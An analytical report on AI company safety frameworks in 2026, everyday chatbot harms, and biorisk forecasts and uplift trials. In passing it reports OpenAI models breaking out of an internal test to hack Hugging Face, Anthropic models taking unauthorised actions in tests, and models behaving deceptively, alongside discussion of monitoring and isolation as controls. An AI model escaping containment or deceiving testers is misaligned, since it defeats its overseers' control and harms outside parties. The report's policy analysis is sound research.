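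Karnofsky's account supports what Collman and colleagues had suspected from outside. They wanted companies to publish estimates of the total risk and stop when it was too high, but he wanted to remove the penalty for admitting danger so that staff could describe it honestly. Under the new policy, a Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high without obliging Anthropic to stop. If the company's case for continuing rests heavily on the risk that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This policy may well make the reports more candid, but they will avert harm only if someone acts on them.

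Karnofsky also conceded to the sceptics that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A company that had made the promise only to look good would probably abandon it as soon as keeping it became painful. He saw this as a reason to stop implying otherwise. Some readers felt misled. On the LessWrong copy of his post, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

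The old promise did have an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next year it broadened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

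Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They welcomed the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, though Anthropic would largely be assessing itself. They also suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, so that outsiders could check whether the company's effort had shifted.

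### The thresholds keep moving

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some amendments strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its rules did not cover. But it narrowed its promise to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, reducing the required number of readers to at least 200 employees. The others receive a version with minimal cuts.

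Anthropic also redefined the point at which AI systems have automated AI research. In February it had set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July a model would cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A doubling in the speed of overall AI progress would also count if automation was a plausible cause. A steady overall pace would not count under this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, because Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway improvement and a steady pace might continue without speeding up.

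That reason is coherent, but the clarification also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic thinks its systems might automate research as soon as early 2027. Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any Risk Report from which it has removed important information.

The May amendment to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify. Anthropic lowered the scale of harm required, from catastrophes far beyond COVID-19 to ones comparable with it or worse. But it raised the ability required of the model, from giving significant help to a team with expert support to standing in for a scarce, world-leading specialist.

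### Public goals in place of promises

The new policy relies heavily on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" but that it will openly grade its progress. Karnofsky thought the threat of embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews would still motivate staff. He expected achievable goals to help, as a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record.

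Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording. Together they allow an early check on his prediction.

| Goal from the first roadmap | Original target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; one follow-up deadline slipped from May to September |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
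| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's judgment |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Beat bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Monitor all important internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
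| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with two areas added |

The missed deadline is some of the better evidence that soft goals can direct effort sensibly. One of the security projects was a study of how Anthropic would work under extreme precautions, including networks cut off from the outside. In May the company postponed the study to speed up ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good in the near term. Karnofsky had worried that the old policy was drawing staff away from such improvements. A rigid promise might have kept them on the less useful study.

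Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic had shifted about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. The roadmap may have contributed, but a company whose models are getting better at hacking has reason to do this anyway.

Other entries are less reassuring. Anthropic had promised to test its own evidence about Claude's behaviour thoroughly, partly by checking whether its methods would catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It also stopped routine checks of its training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a sensible reason to drop the checks, but it does not explain the shortfall in testing. Anthropic then retired the whole goal while it considered which alignment goals work best. It says in the roadmap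 that it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it, but outsiders have little way to check whether it did so here.

When Anthropic decided against a new goal on customer data, it said a major project was already under way and that other internal processes would keep it moving. If so, such work can get done without a public deadline, and the roadmap is not the only reason staff met the goals they did meet. None of these goals has yet required Anthropic to delay a valuable product, which is the situation the sceptics worry about.

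### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Companies can most easily justify relaxing a safeguard by pointing to competition. In its April 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

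The clause has some logic, since a safeguard averts less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the clause is triggered, because one more weakly protected model seems to add little risk once another is available. If several companies reason this way, they can lower their protections one after another, and each step will look small. The requirement to be more careful than the rival slows this decline, but if the rival is very careless, a company can meet the requirement and still have poor safeguards.

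Anthropic's rules for responding to competitors mostly raise its own safety standards. If it has a clear lead with a model capable of automating research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close rivals can make such a case, it promises to match them, and to delay if necessary. It will also try to copy any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay to do so. Mowshowitz pointed out that the rules omit the case he considered most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He assumed that Anthropic would then go ahead.

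### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was developing that had played no part in the hack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

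Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its automated monitoring, which now used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework.

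Supporters of thresholds can say that a voluntary rule stopped something expensive. OpenAI slowed Astra before it was sure the model was dangerous. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September. OpenAI's new rules already covered training runs and tests, but once the company suspected a Critical rating, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The hack alone cannot explain that step, which followed from the threshold.

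Sceptics can answer that OpenAI found its rules inadequate only after an accident. Before the hack, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and tests with tools unmonitored. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it wanted an approach that went beyond the framework. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When the framework came out in April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached the Critical level, and he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI ended up working out many of the details with a model at that level already in development.

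OpenAI gave both the hack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. The hack probably mattered more to the timing, since OpenAI immediately afterwards stopped many of its research models from running code or using internet-connected tools. The hack was also a very public failure, so the episode is only weak evidence that thresholds make companies act without publicity. A two-week pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than the years of delay that Karnofsky feared.

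Evidence about OpenAI's staff is also mixed. Constantin, in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but neither establishes whether more or fewer people were working on biological misuse.

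eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency measures permanent. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented isolated test environments and close monitoring as part of its normal approach from training to release. That is a good sign, but describing a practice is easier than promising to keep it when it becomes expensive.

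Anthropic also paused. Nolan reported that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own models took unauthorised actions during tests. It had already dropped its general promise to pause, so a company can evidently accept a costly delay without having promised to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits on its pace, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His point matters most for biological weapons, because the first serious accident with an engineered pathogen could itself be catastrophic, whereas both companies slowed down after accidents they could recover from.

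## The view that catastrophe rules neglect harms already happening

Supporters and sceptics of capability thresholds disagree about whether companies will keep their promises, but both want to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. Other critics think these priorities are wrong because AI is already harming people. People have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, strangers have used image generators to undress women and children in photographs, and criminals use AI for fraud. These critics believe companies could prevent much of this harm now, and some think work on remote catastrophes makes it harder to do so.

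### Who makes the case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed argument against putting catastrophe first, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies, the risks of entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance "become far more important than the catastrophic ones".

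Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using expected harm to settle the question. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar past events and no precise model, so their probabilities are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Differences that large can reverse a company's priorities, as in the invented example of Harm A and Harm B. They prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

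Their argument weakens the case for biological safeguards less than it might seem to. The risk they call most speculative is an AI system that pursues the wrong goals with catastrophic results. They are more concerned about other dangers, including terrorism, and want society to prepare for AI that helps bioterrorists. They object to policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, such as licences and bans on open-weight models, but a classifier that blocks questions about weapons is neither a licence nor a ban. A review in the online law journal Jotwell pointed out that they also don't object to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

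*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks. This advice relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at a technician's level. That claim has become less credible now that Anthropic thinks its systems might soon automate such research.

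State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in the United States, base their demands on harm to particular people. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies through the National Association of Attorneys General after reporters found chatbots holding sexually suggestive conversations with minors. That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the deaths they cited, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They demanded safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and objected to companies using residents, "especially children, as guinea pigs". They asked for ordinary product safety measures and did not argue against rules on catastrophe.

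### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

The best-known estimate of scale comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the same month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some overlap.

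OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked clinicians to review them, and looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It warned that small changes in method could alter the results considerably, because rare conditions are hard to count. For example, if 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and a hypothetical detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in a thousand other users, more than two in five of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's own detector may be better or worse.

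Even a perfect count would not show how much harm ChatGPT causes, because many of these people would be thinking about suicide without a chatbot, and some may seek help because of one. To set priorities, a company needs to know how many deaths better replies would prevent, which OpenAI did not estimate. At 1.2 million people a week, there are about 62 million cases a year, counting a person again for each week they show these signs. Better replies would save about 620 lives a year if they prevented one death per 100,000 cases, but only about six if they prevented one per ten million.

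OpenAI's tests of its own models give the critics stronger evidence. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of an updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the version it replaced. In difficult conversations about other mental health problems, such as delusions, the share rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it added other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only then.

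OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology, so it launched the model in August 2025 with extra safeguards. It had prepared for a biological attack that might never come while releasing a model that often responded badly to users with delusions. An update about two months later fixed much of the measured problem. The scores probably overstate the improvement, since OpenAI wrote the standards and trained the model to meet them. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39–52% fewer undesirable replies, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

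### Grok's sexualised images

The causal link is clearer for sexual images, because the model produces the harmful material. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to undress women and children surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

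Two campaigning research groups, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics, also studied the images. The Center extrapolated from its sample to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
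|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in total |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

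The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk in his own bikini picture, and its totals do not show how many people had consented. But even if only one in forty of the 1.8 million images lacked consent, that would be 45,000, more than the 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, at its peak in 2023. Other tools could already make such images, but Grok made the abuse far easier and more public. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, called it "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls".

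On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said it would stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Both restrictions applied where reporters could most easily see the results. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, had found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

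### How quickly companies and governments responded

Suicides linked to chatbots first received wide coverage in October 2024, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) shows that the international press was covering Grok's sexualized images of women and children by 3 January.

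| Response | Date | Time since the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces protections for teenagers and people in distress | 2 September 2025 | 7 days after the California lawsuit |
| The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into companion chatbots | 11 September 2025 | 16 days after the California lawsuit |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 5 weeks after the California lawsuit |
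| California's companion-chatbot law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 14 months after the Florida lawsuit |
| X restricts Grok's account | 8 January 2026 | 5 days after international coverage |
| Florida becomes the first US state to sue OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | 9 months after the California lawsuit |
| The EU ban on "nudification" apps applies | 2 December 2026 | 11 months after international coverage of Grok |

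A short gap between coverage and a response does not prove that the coverage caused the response. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 120-day plan with input from more than 90 physicians, which OpenAI is unlikely to have organised in a week. The lawsuit may have brought forward work already under way. The gap for the EU ban would also be longer if counted from the first coverage, because newspapers had been reporting on nudification apps for years before Grok.

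California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report how often they refer users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law sets no capability threshold for these duties, so they also apply to a small company with an old model.

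The EU ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent. Providers may not put a system on the European market without adequate technical safeguards against producing such material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The corresponding maximum for breaking the Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models is 3%. As of 5 December 2026, the ban had applied for only three days, too short a time for evidence of its effect.

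American consumer-protection action against AI companies has moved from letters to lawsuits. Florida accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that it then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that its protections for young users led the industry. That August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Companies have reason to take such cases seriously, because Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*,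 2026).

On the day the eight states sued, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) linked the investigation to unreleased models that had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that the states complained about "cyberhacking agents" as well as harm to children. The officials who police everyday harms are therefore starting to use the same powers against failures that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

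### Whether the two kinds of work compete

The critics have a reason to want less catastrophe prevention if it takes resources away from everyday safety, and otherwise a reason to want more of both. Companies rarely disclose how they divide engineers, classifiers and human reviewers among kinds of harm, so the evidence on whether this trade-off exists is mostly indirect.

Preventing catastrophes and reducing present harms require largely different specialists. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians helped OpenAI improve its replies to people in distress, and few of them could have tested a model's knowledge of pathogens instead. But both kinds of work need many of the same engineers to retrain models and build new checks into products. Both also use computing power. OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models, which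 use more computing for each answer, and its biological safeguards pass suspicious conversations to a more expensive model.

The similar design can also save effort, because a company that has software to pick out risky conversations and hand them to a second model can reuse much of it for another kind of harm. The company would still need suitable examples and experts to judge the results. Filters are also less suited to conversations about suicide than to those about weapons, because someone in crisis needs a good answer, and blocking it may leave that person worse off.

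OpenAI and California have both worked on catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. OpenAI improved its handling of distress in the months after it gave GPT-5 a High rating in biology. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens while it was slowing down work on its most capable models. California's governor signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, and SB 243 two weeks apart. These examples are evidence against a simple trade-off, though either effort might have moved faster without the other.

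Comparisons between companies weakly support the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with large-scale risks, asked eight experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the three highest grades for current harms, from C- to C+, and all got a C+ for their safety frameworks. Meta got a D+ for both. xAI, graded before the flood of images, got an F for current harms and a D+ for its framework. Companies with better frameworks did not tend to do worse on current harms, as they should have if attention to catastrophe drove out attention to everyday harm.

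The grades are limited evidence. The same experts gave both sets, and well-funded companies can afford to do more in both areas. "Current harms" covered results on standard safety tests, privacy, watermarking and protection against tampering, so the grade did not directly measure suicides or sexual images. But the Institute also urged OpenAI to do more to prevent "AI psychosis and suicide", which suggests that people who worry about catastrophe can also care about people being harmed now.

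Both kinds of safety work compete for money with the much larger effort to make models more powerful. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated staffing and called investment in safety roles a "rounding error" beside spending on that effort. If that is roughly right, a company could expand both kinds of safety work by moving a small share of its spending. Taking a biologist off weapons testing would free very little for other safety work.

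### Harms with and without advocates

Defenders of catastrophe rules can reply that victims of everyday harms already have advocates. Bereaved parents can sue, and attorneys general can win votes by acting on such cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that sues technology companies, headed its announcement of three new cases against OpenAI with a quote from a parent who said that, because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine." No family is suing over an AI-assisted pandemic, because nobody has died in one. If outside pressure already makes companies work on visible harms, a public rule may add more protection where that pressure is missing.

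The record partly supports this reply. OpenAI and X both announced changes within about a week of bad publicity. But the pressure came only after people had been hurt, and it mainly affected the company in the headlines. OpenAI announced its teen protections ten months after the first widely reported lawsuit against Character.AI, and a week after it faced a similar suit. A rule made in advance could have required tests for distress before anyone died, just as capability thresholds require tests for biological weapons. SB 243 partly does this, but legislators also wrote it after the first deaths.

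The reply also does little for the victims who most concern Narayanan and Kapoor. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn why, and seldom has a transcript to show a reporter. Incident records do not fill the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports and so has the same biases. OpenAI's criteria for catastrophic risks also leave out many of these harms, because a tracked risk must be sudden or impossible to remedy. A slow injustice can therefore go unreported and fall outside the safety frameworks, even if it affects more people than the cases that reach court.

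## Whether biological and cyber misuse carry the larger expected harm

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can put a trustworthy probability on an AI catastrophe. Supporters of capability thresholds need at least a rough estimate, because the time and money they want companies to spend on biological and cyber safeguards could instead go to helping users in distress or victims of image abuse. The evidence on biological weapons comes from forecasts and from experiments on how much AI helps people with the relevant work. The evidence on cyber misuse also includes real attacks.

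### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%.

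That estimate rose to 1.5% when participants assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median risk in that world was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if frontier models had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks and major economies required synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. The experts thus expected the two measures together to remove most of the risk that AI had added, but the 0.4% figure does not show how much the AI safeguards would achieve alone.

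Forecasters also disagree a great deal, which a median doesn't show. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, put a similar question to 77 forecasters and again got a median of 0.3%. A quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their question covered accidental leaks as well as attacks, and chatbot safeguards might do little about accidents in professional laboratories. It also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage even if fewer people died.

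### From probabilities to deaths

The experts forecast only the probability that the toll would exceed 100,000, so multiplying that probability by 100,000 gives the minimum expected deaths. The minimum is 1,250 a year at 1.25% and 400 at 0.4%, so the two measures would avert at least 850 deaths a year in expectation. The table repeats the calculation for larger average tolls.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | At 1.25%, with capable AI | At 0.4%, with AI and both measures | Deaths averted a year |
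|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, the minimum | 300 | 1,250 | 400 | 850 |
| 2.5 million | 7,500 | 31,250 | 10,000 | 21,250 |
| 20 million, about the toll of COVID-19 | 60,000 | 250,000 | 80,000 | 170,000 |

Every row uses the same probabilities, but the deaths averted differ by a factor of 200. The average death toll in the middle row comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI study of attacks by individuals or very small groups. That average covers epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, so the average for those that kill more than 100,000 should be somewhat higher.

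Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people today could make a suitable virus and avoid being stopped, that the chance of one of them mounting an attack is about 1% a year, and that an attack has about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic. Simulating the uncertainty in each step gave a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths a year. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and also helped them plan attacks well, the chance would rise to 1% and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median answers for this scenario were lower, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths.

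These central figures are medians, so they probably understate expected harm. The simulated results for the AI scenario ranged from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and in such a lopsided distribution a few very high results raise the mean well above the median. If the results followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for such estimates, the mean would be nearly 60,000. A company weighing expected harm should use the mean, although it depends on the results that Righetti was least sure about.

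Very large epidemics account for much of the average toll. Most of the sources Righetti compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Few such epidemics have occurred, and the forecasters Righetti consulted thought people were much less likely to cause one than the record of natural epidemics would suggest.

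Other forecasters have given the extreme cases much more weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament into yearly rates. For the years to 2030, superforecasters put the yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.04%, and biosecurity experts at 0.18%. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, so these rates imply at least 32,000 and 144,000 expected deaths a year. The rates are hard to reconcile with the later surveys. If the chance of any human-caused epidemic above 100,000 deaths is 0.3%, the experts' 0.18% would mean more than half of such epidemics kill at least 80 million people. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part in the tournament, so their figure deserves little weight.

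Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the estimates vary enormously. But even the lowest estimate in the table is not negligible, and a company that ignored the probabilities would still have to choose between safeguards. The estimates show that a company most needs to know whether AI really gives more people the ability to make a virus, and how bad the worst epidemics could be. Experiments can help answer the first question.

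### What the uplift trials found

The most striking results come from tests of written work. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the chance of success depends on the internet group's success rate. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 34%. If 1% had succeeded, it would be about 4.5%.

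The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scoring by carrying out selected protocols in a laboratory. These tests show that a high-scoring protocol can work when skilled people carry it out, but the non-experts did not have to carry out the protocols they wrote.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect across several computer-based tests. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

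Anthropic gave its participants a task closer to what an attacker would have to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, though in groups this small, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the average score. In an earlier round, Anthropic found that its model gave novices some help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The Institute found no such trial from the six other developers it examined.

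Only one large trial has put novices in a laboratory for weeks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading AI models that had no safety classifiers. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had no teacher.

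The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures before failing, which could matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

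So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

### Why a good plan can fail in the laboratory

An AI model can supply almost the whole answer to a written test, but in a laboratory the novice still has to do the physical work. Contamination kills cells, and a beginner may not recognise an unhealthy culture. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to perform the physical steps.

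Novices also struggle to catch a model's mistakes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate. An expert might have spotted the errors or asked a better question. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

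This difference matters for company thresholds, because most companies rely heavily on written tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that such tests do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 precautions, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible.

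Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for most of today's risk, though there are only about 150,000 of them. They already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so they might gain more from a good written plan. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 PhD-level biologists on planning tasks. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable. No one has run a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

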